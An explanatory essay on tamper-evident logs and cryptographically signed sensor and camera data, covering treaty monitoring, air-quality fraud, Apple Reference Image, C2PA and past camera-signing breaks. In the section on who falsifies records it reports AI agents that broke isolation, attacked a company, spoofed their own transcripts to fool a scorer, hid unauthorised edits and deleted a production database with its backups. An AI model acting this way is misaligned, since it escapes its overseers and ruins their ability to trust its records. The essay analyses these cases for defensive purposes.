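# Tamper-evident logs and signed sensor data as a preserved record of what happened

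## What tamper-evident records can show and what they are made of

A tamper-evident record is a measurement, image or event stored in a way that lets anyone who checks it detect later changes, but does not prevent them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on restraining AI systems with powerful access rights, gives a slightly wider definition for audit trails, under which a checker should be able to detect modifications, deletions and gaps, and each entry should include an identity, a decision point and a time. The tools are mostly old cryptographic methods, combined with lists that can only grow and copies kept by outsiders.

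An ordinary database is not tamper-evident. Anyone with write access can replace a value, and the old value is lost unless somebody kept a copy. People who later write reports from the database repeat the new value in good faith.

Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, run by Fujitsu, and its branch managers, known as subpostmasters, had to make good the shortfalls that appeared in it. In a December 2019 judgment, put online by the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2026), Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look like the subpostmaster's own work. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. The experts could therefore give the court only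 a rough figure for how often staff had used these powers, which was 2,175 uses of one powerful role between 2009 and 2019, or about one every working day.

The words around the numbers in a dataset can change while the numbers stay the same. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared archived copies of datasets with the versions then online, as The Journalist's Resource explains. Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, quotes their finding that agencies had substantially altered 114 of 232 datasets and had noted the change in only 15. In 106 of the 114, "sex" had replaced "gender". Most of the alterations were to classifications such as column headers, but 25 were to descriptions, such as a dataset's introduction. A summary is the part most people read, and someone can rewrite it without access to the measurements.

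An AI agent (a program in which a language model takes actions such as running commands) with administrator rights can also do all of this to every table in a system within seconds.

### A city with 1,000 monitors

Suppose a city runs 1,000 air-quality monitors, each taking one reading a minute. That makes 525.6 million readings a year, or about 17 a second. Each reading contains only a monitor number, a time and a concentration, such as 18.4 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. The raw record is the reading as first stored, before anyone has averaged, corrected or interpreted it.

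The city is invented, but its scale is plausible. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chinese national network of more than 1,600 stations that report every hour, which makes about 14 million hourly reports a year. The invented city has fewer stations but produces about 37 times as many readings because it samples every minute.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestations

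A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is one word or a year of readings. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and the probability that any two distinct readings among the city's 525.6 million share a hash by accident is about one in 10^60.

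On its own, though, a hash protects little. Someone who can overwrite a reading can usually overwrite the hash stored next to it.

A digital signature makes that second step much harder. The signer keeps a secret key and gives out a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key, and working out the secret key from the public one is infeasible with a sound algorithm. If monitor 417 signs "monitor 417, 12:31, 18.4", a newspaper that holds the public key can confirm that nobody has since changed 18.4 to 8.4. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives signatures two uses, detecting unauthorised modification and authenticating the signer. The recipient can therefore also show someone else that the claimed signer did sign, which makes the signature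 hard to disown. All of this depends on the secret key having stayed secret.

A public key is just a long number, so the newspaper needs a certificate to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device, person or organisation. The monitor's manufacturer might sign one that reads "this key belongs to monitor 417". The newspaper then has to trust one key, the manufacturer's, instead of finding out for itself who owns each of 1,000 keys.

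An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own hardware and software state. Monitor 417 might attest that it started up with firmware version 3.2 and attach the firmware's hash. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for such exchanges over the internet, defines three roles. The device, called the Attester, produces Evidence about itself; a Verifier appraises the Evidence against a policy; and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. The Verifier is separate because hardly anyone who reads air-quality figures could judge whether a firmware hash is acceptable.

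### Five claims that people run together

People tend to take "cryptographically verified" to mean five different things about a record at once. Each of these claims needs different support, and cryptography provides none for the last.

1. *The data are unchanged.* Hashes and signatures support this claim very well, on one condition: the hash or public key used for the check has to come from somewhere the falsifier could not reach.
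2. *The data came from this device.* A signature supports this, together with a certificate for the device's key, and an attestation adds evidence about the software that was running. Strictly, the signature shows only that somebody or something used the key. A thief with a copy of the key produces equally valid signatures, and so does a genuine monitor that receives made-up numbers at its input.
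3. *The data existed by this time.* A trusted timestamp, meaning a signed statement by an outside service that certain data existed at a given time, supports this. So does an entry in a log whose state outsiders recorded on that day. Both set a latest possible date. A timestamp of 12:32 rules out that someone invented the reading at 12:40, but someone could have invented it the week before.
4. *Nothing is missing.* Cryptography goes about halfway. Serial numbers and an append-only log (a list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed) expose the loss of a reading that once had an entry. A reading that never got one leaves nothing to hash.
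5. *The scene was what it seemed.* No signature, timestamp or log bears on this. If somebody sprays water in front of an air monitor, a trick that Greenstone and colleagues mention from press reports, the monitor measures cleaner air and signs an accurate record of it.

Definitions tend to promise too much on the fourth claim. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* includes "gaps" among the things a tamper-evident trail should reveal, and a trail can reveal that an entry is missing between 4,211 and 4,213. Detecting an event that nobody logged requires an independent estimate of how many events there should be. This is easy for the monitors because each is scheduled to produce 1,440 readings a day. A count of 1,439 shows that one is missing, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a power cut or deliberate interference. A loose rule about how much data is required can also permit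 long gaps. Before automation, according to Greenstone and colleagues, China required only five days of data for a monthly average of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), so a station could report nothing for the other 25. The automated network requires 27 days.

Only other evidence about the same air, such as a second monitor, a satellite or a person standing there, can help with the fifth claim. AI safety researchers face the same weakness when they ask what happens if an AI system can tamper with the sensors people use to judge its work. The logging literature acknowledges this limit. *Transparency Logs*, a transparency.dev guide by engineers who build logging systems, warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs."

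### Who might falsify a record

An outsider with no legitimate access can interfere with readings as they cross the network, steal an employee's password and do whatever that employee could do, or walk up to a monitor in the street. Signatures made inside the monitor deal with the first attack and much of the second, because a stolen database password does not give the outsider the monitor's secret key. They do not deal with attacks made in person at the monitor.

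The operator, here the city, has access to far more: the database, the backups, the published averages, the siting and maintenance of the monitors, and the off switch. It may also have a reason to misuse that access. In China the central government had made cleaner air a target for local officials, and those officials' bureaus collected the readings and passed them on without validation. Greenstone and colleagues compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after each city switched to automatic real-time reporting. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35% at the switch and stayed up. The PM10 instruments had not changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on those dates, so the increase is hard to explain except by earlier underreporting. When the cities were analyzed separately, 33 of the 74 with usable estimates showed signs of underreporting.

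Protecting the data in transmission may have shifted the pressure to the stations themselves. A later reform put contractors in charge of the stations to keep local interference out. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, reported pollution then trended downward for years, while the satellite measures dropped initially and then stayed flat. The divergence is a warning sign of interference at the stations, but it isn't proof, because satellites are much less precise than ground stations.

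Buyers most easily forget insiders at the vendor. The company that makes the monitors writes their firmware, may have loaded their keys at the factory, and often keeps a remote support channel. An employee with those powers can alter a reading before the monitor signs it, so the false value carries a valid signature. Horizon had no such signatures, but Fujitsu's support staff were insiders of this kind, able to change branch accounts despite being several steps removed from the branches. Contractors with database rights belong in the same group. An indictment described by the US Justice Department alleges that one man deleted about 96 databases of government information and, about a minute after deleting one of them, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

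Software with high privileges, including AI agents, can also tamper with records. The fullest account so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. The report examines a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test, and that were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a shared message board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset wrote about tampering with their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified steps. The agents had replaced part of the system that executes commands, so that the transcript listed one command while another one ran. In one trial, the listed command should have printed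 "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST".

For the period up to 13 July, METR found no successful change to an entry already written. Agents could edit the log files inside their own containers (the sealed-off environments they worked in), but the real transcripts were stored elsewhere. The falsifications METR saw were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Here the first claim held but the fifth did not, because the stored record stayed intact while some of what went into it was false from the start.

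Many agents keep less secure records than that. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most of them write to a simple log file which a malicious add-on can overwrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a NIST centre now calls for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. Such tampering by agents seems to be rare in ordinary use. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once hid its own unauthorised file edits from the change history, according to a summary by the newsletter writer kenhuangus, who puts concealment of that kind below 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use of the later Mythos 5.1 found no long-term evasion of oversight. But even rare tampering could do serious damage when one interaction can reach the whole archive.

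### Why detection is the more attainable goal

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume the worst case, in which the person who runs the log is the adversary. Because that person owns the disks, they can delete files, restore an old backup or turn off the machine, and no mathematics can prevent it. Crosby and Wallach therefore call prevention impractical and ask for guaranteed detection instead.

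To prevent tampering, controls have to work on every account, support tool and copy for as long as the record matters. Horizon had permission controls, but one entire Fujitsu support team held the system's most powerful role for many years, even though internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to have it. Write-once storage devices reduce the opportunities for tampering, but protection then depends entirely on the device and on whoever has physical access to it.

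Detection requires much less. Suppose that every midnight the city computes one hash over that day's readings and sends it to a newspaper, a university and a rival city. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a year of them takes up less than 12 kilobytes, and together they commit the city to all 525.6 million readings. To change one reading from last March unnoticed, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do, or alter all three outside copies. The scheme is crude because the operator can still change the day's readings unnoticed until midnight, and checking a single reading means fetching the whole day's data. Real logs reduce both problems by using trees of hashes.

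A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach build their design around this requirement and assume at least one honest auditor. If the operator knows that nobody will ever compare a particular published hash with a later one, the operator can rewrite the entries it covers without being caught. The altered federal datasets were also discovered by comparison, though no cryptography was involved. The official change log for one of them was empty, but archived copies existed outside the agencies, and two researchers compared them with the agencies' versions.

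Detecting a loss does not restore the data. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that an agent deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. A hash of the database kept in a newspaper's safe would have confirmed the loss, and could have been used to verify a surviving copy if one had existed. But a 32-byte hash does not contain enough information to rebuild a database.

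## Signing data inside the camera or sensor

A signature cannot reveal changes made to data before it was signed, so the place in the device where signing happens matters. Engineers working on arms control had to take this problem seriously early on, because their measuring instruments would be on the territory of the state being monitored.

### A seismometer on the other side's soil

Suppose two nuclear powers agree to stop underground tests, and each lets the other install seismometers on its territory. The state that receives the data (the monitor) worries that the state where the instrument stands (the host) will replace the trace of an explosion with one recorded when there was no explosion. Encrypting the whole stream would make that very hard, but no host would agree to it, since an encrypted stream could contain anything, including military intelligence. So the host has to be able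 to read every message, and the monitor has to be sure that the host cannot forge one.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treated these as two separate requirements. The instrument sends its reading unencrypted, along with an authenticator. This is a value computed from the reading with a secret key sealed inside the instrument. The host can see the reading but cannot compute a valid authenticator for a different one.

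The host can object that the monitor, which supplied the instrument, may have kept a copy of the key and could use it to forge an authenticated record of an explosion that never happened. Simmons (1988) solved this in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only its own part of the system. For example, the monitor's box could sign the reading and the host's box could sign the result. A forger would need both keys, so a third state could believe the record as long as it did not suspect the monitor and host of working together. Simmons assumed that a sound instrument existed and that all the cheating would happen in the data.

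Simmons also found that a readable message can carry hidden information in its signature. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures, and a device can choose among them to encode hidden bits, which is called a subliminal channel. This mattered for a proposal to let the Soviet Union count American missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, because ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. A signing camera could leak its serial number in the same way, through signatures that look ordinary.

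By 1992 Sandia had reached a third generation of hardware for authenticating seismic data. A mailing-list notice, *Seismic Data Authenticator* (1997), describes a Sandia report on the device and says it criticised algorithms supplied by the US National Security Agency as deficient. The notice is weak evidence for that criticism, but the host and the monitor do also have to trust whoever chose the algorithm. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014), a later American design called the Red Box combines secret-key and public-key methods so that the host can review the data and redact some of it, while the monitor can still trust the rest.

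### Test-ban stations and safeguards cameras

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running. It carries more than 30 gigabytes of data a day between the stations, a data centre in Vienna and the member states, according to the *International Data Centre* page of the CTBTO, which runs the network.

Mukhortova's poster on test-ban inspections compares keyed hashes (HMACs) with digital signatures as ways to authenticate data. The same shared key both generates and verifies an HMAC, so everyone who can check a message can also forge one. That is acceptable between two parties who trust each other, but more than 180 states have signed the test-ban treaty. Public-key signatures avoid the problem. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* therefore recommended public-key methods for a treaty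 with many parties. It also recommended authentication at all critical stations.

In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos wanted the commands sent to stations to be signed as well as the data. Otherwise an intruder could leave the data alone and order a station to change its settings. Someone also has to generate the keys and vouch for them. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed a separate system to do this.

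The stations use physical security and data checks as well as cryptography. *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, whose status the station sends along with its measurements. Analysts also watch the background noise for sudden changes and compare each station's signal with the rest of the network. If one station records no tremor while its neighbours record a large one, analysts have reason to be suspicious even if every signature is valid.

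Ordinary seismic networks can be much less secure. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team could interrupt and even falsify data from networked seismic sensors. The article contrasts them with the test-ban network, which sends its data through encrypted connections. Such encryption protects data only in transit, whereas a signature stays with the archived record so that someone can check it years later.

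The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem because its cameras sit inside other people's plants. In a 2016 bulletin, the IAEA counted over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras have long-lasting batteries in case the power fails, three layers of cryptographic protection, and a secure core that encloses the optical sensor and critical electronics. The camera signs each image inside this enclosure, close to the sensor, and an inspector validates the signature afterwards. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, if someone interferes with the housing, the housing shows the damage and records details of the event.

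The housing protects the signing key and the short stretch of wiring that carries the image before it is signed. Once the image leaves the housing, the signature protects it. If a plant already owns an instrument, engineers can split off the signal close to the sensor and authenticate the copy, which gives the inspectors a trusted version without replacing the instrument.

### Where in the pipeline to sign

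A phone is not protected by a sealed vault, and its sensor data goes through many steps before becoming a finished picture. Each pixel of a typical colour sensor measures light through a red, green or blue filter. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), corrects for the lens, adjusts brightness and contrast, often merges several exposures, and compresses the result. The phone can sign the data at the start or end of this process, or an app can sign it later.

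Signing on the sensor chip leaves an attacker the fewest options, which are to break into the chip or to put something false in front of the lens. But the chip signs raw values that nobody can usefully look at, and any correction to them invalidates the signature. Somebody therefore has to turn the values into a picture and vouch for the result.

PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* describes a sensor that researchers at ETH Zurich presented in 2026. The chip signs images, video or sound at the moment of capture, and the signature then goes into a public register such as a blockchain, where anyone can compare it with the original data. Fernando Cardes, one of the developers, argues that a forger would have to attack the chip physically, which would make mass forgery for social media practically impossible. That is plausible, but "foolproof" is too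 strong, because a state with a laboratory might still attack a chip to fake one important picture.

Felix Franke, who developed the chip with Cardes, goes further, saying it hardly matters whether the people and technology that handle the data afterwards are trustworthy. That is fair for changes to the signed data, but a checker still has to trust whoever says that a given public key belongs to a real sensor. The practical obstacle is cost, because manufacturers would have to redesign their sensors, whereas they can add signing at a later stage of the pipeline with a software or firmware update.

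Most signing cameras on sale sign the picture after processing it, so people can immediately view the exact file that was signed. This doesn't protect the processing software or the wiring between the sensor and the main processor, where an attacker could replace the real feed with a synthetic one. Security cameras can follow a standard from the industry group ONVIF, under which the camera signs groups of video frames and accounts for every frame, so cutting four seconds out of a recording makes verification fail.

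Signing in an app is the cheapest option because it needs no new hardware, which matters a great deal to someone filming with an old phone. It is also the most vulnerable, because the app receives its pictures from the operating system, and anyone who controls the operating system can give it a synthetic image to sign. The human-rights organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which builds secure mobile software, started on such tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Their work became ProofMode (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*).

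The city faces the same choice with its air monitors. One common type counts flashes of light scattered by particles and converts the counts to micrograms with a calibration factor. If the main board of monitor 417 signs the converted figure, 18.4, an insider at the vendor can alter the factor beforehand and the signature will still be valid. If the counter signs the raw counts, anyone can redo the conversion later, with a better factor if one exists. The figure of 18.4 is then unsigned, so the city has to publish how it converts the counts.

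### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple brought signing at the sensor to a mass-market phone in September 2026. *Apple Reference Image* (Apple, 2026), a post by the company's security and camera teams, describes the design. The phone creates a signed "digital negative" that Apple's servers later develop into a picture. Apple split the work this way because raw signed values don't make a viewable picture, and a signature added at the end of the pipeline comes too late to expose data injected between the sensor and the processor.

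Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line, and the private key never leaves the sensor, according to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch. Apple certifies only the public key. A factory record links the sensor's key to that of the phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, so that Apple can later check that the two parts belong to the same phone.

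When the photographer selects reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its firmware cannot modify the pixel data. The sensor signs the pixels and the metadata it produces itself immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. An attacker who controls the phone's software through a jailbreak should therefore be unable to change the pixels before they are signed.

Some information, such as the focal length and the boundaries of the digital zoom, comes from elsewhere in the phone. The Secure Enclave signs these values, which cannot alter the pixels. The negative also includes an earliest and a latest time of capture from Apple's timestamp service. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple Reference Image*, an article for the Swiss site macprime, that all of this goes into a DNG raw-image file, which the user can keep on the phone indefinitely or send to someone else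 undeveloped.

Development happens in Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data in them. The servers check both signatures and the pairing of the parts, and they confirm that approved software handled the image, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). A neural network also scores how well the data match the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. After these checks, the servers do the demosaicing, tone adjustment and compression that the sensor skipped. Apple's signing service then signs the resulting JPEG, and reference images from all phones have the same Apple signature.

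The owner ends up with an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit, and a reference image to compare it with. If someone erases a bystander from the photograph, the bystander is still visible in the reference image.

How far outsiders can check the development step is debatable. In a post quoted in Tsai (2026), *Apple Reference Image*, Apple invites experts to examine the rendering software, and it enters each production version in a public tamper-evident log. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, which criticises Private Cloud Compute in general, objects that Apple offers no reproducible build, so outsiders cannot compile the published source and confirm that it matches what the servers run. Outside auditors examined Apple's controls over provisioning these servers, but their report, which Apple published, covers a period that ended in April 2026,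 more than four months before the camera feature launched. The scoring network is closed by design. Gregory finds this secrecy defensible because publishing the network would help forgers, but it puts a private, probabilistic judgement alongside an otherwise yes-or-no check.

A more practical weakness is that, after development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and purges it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. The negative is the raw record and the only file containing the sensor's data signed by the sensor itself. By default, then, the owner keeps only Apple's rendering and Apple's assurance that it is faithful. Anyone who may need the picture as evidence should save the negative as well.

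The feature is also limited for now. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, not the ultra-wide or telephoto cameras, and the photographer has to switch it on and choose the mode before taking the picture. That rules out many of the pictures people most want to authenticate, because people seldom expect the events they witness. Apple excluded China at launch, citing regulatory requirements in a footnote to its announcement. Capture was also unavailable in the EU at launch, although users there could develop and view reference images. Viewing requires version 27 of Apple's operating systems, and Apple has opened programming interfaces that let other companies' apps on those systems display the images.

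Image forensics specialist Hany Farid told Axios that significant adoption would take time because people need new hardware and have to choose to take such a photo (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026). But he considered it symbolically important that a company of Apple's size was taking up the problem.

### C2PA cameras and phones

The main alternative is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Leica, Sony and Nikon use it in cameras, and Google uses it in its Pixel 10 phones. A C2PA manifest, the signed provenance data attached to a file, consists mainly of assertions. A camera might add assertions that it created the file, with its settings and the time, and an editing program might later add one that somebody cropped the picture. One assertion contains a hash of the image, which ties the manifest to that content.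 The signing software collects the hashes of all the assertions into a single claim and signs it.

To check a photograph, a viewer program recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and follows the signer's certificate up to the authority that issued it. It then looks for that authority on the C2PA trust list. If the authority is missing, the program treats the signer as unknown, even if the signature is valid. This prevents someone from passing off a homemade certificate as a famous camera maker's, but it doesn't ensure that the assertions are correct.

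Companies submit their products to a C2PA conformance programme, which gives each product an assurance level based on how well it protects its signing key and the software around it. The programme began in 2025 with two levels. The higher one, Level 2, broadly requires keys held in hardware and attestation by the device. In September 2025 Google announced that the Pixel 10's camera app had reached Level 2. A security chip in the phone holds the keys, and the phone has to attest that it is genuine and is running the genuine app before it can get a certificate.

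The Pixel signs a finished JPEG after the phone has processed it. Its Level 2 rating is therefore good evidence that a thief would struggle to misuse the key, but not that the sensor signed anything. People could easily mistake it for a rating of the whole path from light to file. Apple's criticism of C2PA is strongest on this gap between capture and signing. Apple argues in its post that provenance attached after capture can be compromised at any point in the editing chain, and that a viewer couldn't tell.

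Even so, this is mostly a criticism of how manufacturers have used the standard. A C2PA manifest could in principle include or point to a signature made on the sensor, and any C2PA viewer could then display the result. The Pixel also has a large practical advantage over the iPhone because its camera app automatically attaches credentials to every JPEG. A newsroom that receives pictures from strangers may benefit more from weaker protection on nearly every photo from a phone than from stronger protection on a few.

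### The photographer's privacy

A signature that identifies a camera can also identify its owner. If the same camera signs a holiday snapshot posted under a real name and an anonymous picture of a massacre, the shared public key connects the two. Apple designed its common signature to prevent this, and in its post it criticizes C2PA systems for tying images to a public identity. That criticism applies well to a camera with one long-lived certificate but much less to the Pixel 10, because Google gives each picture its own key and certificate so that outsiders cannot link pictures by their signatures.

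Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the iPhone feature could verify that several images came from the same phone. A reader pointed out under the post that Apple's text instead requires that an outside observer be unable to tell whether any two reference images came from the same device.

The protection has limits that matter to a photographer at risk. Apple's revocation service, which can declare a picture invalid later, keeps a record of which sensor produced which photo. The record contains no image data and the public cannot see it, but a government or an intruder might try to get at it. Sharing the undeveloped negative is riskier. Apple's guidance, quoted by another of Schneier's readers, warns that this may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever zoom the photographer used. 9to5Mac found a similar warning in a test version of the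 software, about sharing a photo with all its data. Someone who zooms in to keep a companion out of the picture could therefore expose that companion by sending the negative.

So the file that is most useful as evidence protects anonymity least, and the safer version exists only after Apple's servers have processed the file. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised this dependence on Apple's servers soon after the design came out, along with the question of photographs taken of a screen.

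### Who controls the certificates

Apple certifies the sensor keys, runs the servers that check them, signs the final picture and decides which pictures to revoke. This keeps the system simple and makes Apple solely responsible if a step fails. But anyone who gained control of the signing service could put a valid signature on a picture that no sensor took. C2PA divides control among the coalition that keeps the trust list, the certificate authorities on it and the companies that make the products. As a result, a viewer depends on more organisations, and a careless certificate authority can harm everyone who relies on the list.

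Neither arrangement meets Simmons's standard, under which each party has to trust only its own part. The city could come closer to it than a phone maker can, because its monitors raise no privacy concerns and it can publish all 1,000 public keys with a street address for each. A university would visit each site and add a second certificate to the manufacturer's, stating which lamp post the monitor hangs on. Readers would accept data only from keys with both certificates, so an insider at the manufacturer who made up a 1,001st monitor would need an accomplice at the university to get its data accepted.

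## Stopping a genuine device from signing data it did not capture

Two certificates on monitor 417's key can show that the monitor exists and which lamp post it hangs on, but not that everything the key signs came from air that passed through the monitor. Well-built devices keep the key in a secure element, a chip that uses secret keys without releasing them. The chip usually receives only a hash to sign. The hash of an invented reading looks just like the hash of a real one, so the chip signs both. An attacker who controls what reaches the chip can therefore get invented readings signed without stealing the key.

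In the first camera systems that researchers broke, stealing the signing key was easier than getting the camera to sign data it had not captured. Camera makers have since become much better at protecting keys, and attackers now target the software that uses them.

### Canon and Nikon, 2010 and 2011

From about 2002, Canon sold cameras that could add verification data to each photograph. It also sold a kit for checking the data, which cost about $700 by 2011. In *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, Sklyarov (2011) explained how the data worked and why they could be forged. Sklyarov was an analyst at ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sells password-recovery and forensic software.

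The data were keyed hashes, so the camera had to hold the same secret that the kit relied on. In older models such as the EOS 30D, all cameras of the same model shared one key. Sklyarov could run his own code on one camera, read the key from its memory, and use it to forge pictures from any other camera of that model. In 2007 Canon began giving each camera its own key, but this made forgery no harder. The details that determined the key, including the camera's serial number, were in the photograph's file, where a forger could change them. A key from one camera could therefore be used for a picture supposedly taken by any other.

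ElcomSoft published forged photographs that Canon's kit accepted as originals. Computerworld reported that one showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon.

Nikon's system seemed more secure because it used public-key signatures, so the checking software needed no secret. But the camera still had to store the private key, and ElcomSoft extracted it. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) lists nine affected models, which were all the current ones with the feature. Both makers' systems failed because they did not store the key securely.

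Neither company's reply did much to help people with signed photographs. Sklyarov told Canon in September 2010 and had received no answer by the time of his talk about six months later, although Photography Bay (2011) noted that Canon Europe had asked users of the software to get in touch. Nikon first sent ElcomSoft a standard suggestion to contact the dealer. In July 2011 Nikon's American branch issued an advisory, reproduced in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011), which confirmed that third-party websites had reported a vulnerability and gave a telephone number but no fix. Katalov pointed out that a real repair would have meant redesigning the key storage, admitting the problem and revoking the old key. His account implies that the models shared that key, in which case revoking it would have discredited every genuine picture they had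 signed.

Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for the cameras it had already sold. For future cameras, he recommended doing the calculation in a chip that never exposes the key. He also recommended preventing the camera from running anyone else's code, because an intruder could otherwise use the chip without extracting the key. Google put such a chip in its Pixel phones, but fifteen years after Sklyarov's talk, preventing intruders from running their own code was still a problem.

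### The Nikon Z6 III, 2025

On 27 August 2025 Nikon launched a C2PA service for its Z6 III camera. The service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust, lasted about a week. The photographer Adam Horshack noticed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would merge a new exposure with a raw file already on the memory card without checking which camera had produced the file.

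Horshack used a second Z6 III, without the C2PA feature, to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!". The certified camera merged this photograph with a black frame and signed the result, and a public checking tool accepted it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*. Within weeks Horshack had the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

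The flaw was in the camera's rule about what to sign. The camera signed any picture it produced, when it should have signed only what its own sensor had captured. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also stresses that he had not broken the cryptography.

Nikon responded far better than it had in 2011. It suspended the service and apologized, then e-mailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces the apology. Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

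### The Pixel, 2026

In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) attacked a design that protects its keys much better. Before Google certifies a signing key, the phone has to provide an attestation showing that its startup software is genuine and locked, and how recent its security updates are. Rooting an Android phone (taking full control of it) usually involves unlocking the startup software. The attestation reveals this, so Google refuses the certificate.

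An intruder can also take control through a software flaw after the phone has started normally, without making anything the phone attests to false. Google's servers still issue the certificate, and the intruder can have the security chip sign any file. David Buchanan, a security researcher, did this with an AI-generated image and a video. The image passed as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app, and YouTube labelled the video as captured with a camera. The keys stayed in the chip throughout, but the operating system between the camera and the chip was compromised.

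Google had partly anticipated this in its launch post, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), which cautioned that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and so on keeping both up to date. By August 2026, updating was not enough, because ready-made tools for taking control of fully updated Pixels were circulating in public. Buchanan attributes this partly to language models helping people find flaws faster than Google can ship patches. He says he reported the problem at least 90 days before publishing. On the day his post appeared, Google apparently removed the label from his YouTube video by hand, which did not address other forgeries.

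Buchanan originally made his forgeries with fault injection, a hardware attack that needs no software flaw. The attacker briefly disturbs a device's hardware so that it makes an error. Buchanan caused errors in the tables that control which program can use which part of the memory, and this gave him control of the operating system. The attacker needs the phone in hand and some cheap equipment, which rules out remote attacks but hardly limits a forger, who can buy a phone. The attack does not affect the security chip, and the phone still passes attestation.

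Hardware flaws are hard, but sometimes possible, to patch. An update stopped the attack on a cheap Samsung phone by switching on extra protection for the memory tables, but the attack still worked on Pixels when Buchanan wrote.

### Narrowing what the key will sign

The Z6 III's flaw was easy to fix in principle. Horshack suggested that the camera should refuse to sign multiple exposures, and PetaPixel suggested that it should use only signed pictures to make them. Either rule closes that route, but cameras have many other features that combine, convert or retouch pictures, and the maker has to find every one that lets in outside data.

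Such a rule would not have protected the Pixel, because the software that enforces it runs on the operating system, which the intruder controls. The signing has to happen somewhere the operating system cannot reach, as in Apple's sensor-level design. If the Pixel's chip had received pixels directly from the sensor, control of the operating system would not have been enough to make it sign data the camera did not capture.

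C2PA's security guidance for version 2.0 of its standard lists injecting false data between the lens and the processor as an attack to expect. But it treats attacks that rely on breaking the security of other technology as out of scope. Using a rooted phone arguably falls into that category, which is a problem because it may well be the most likely attack on a phone camera.

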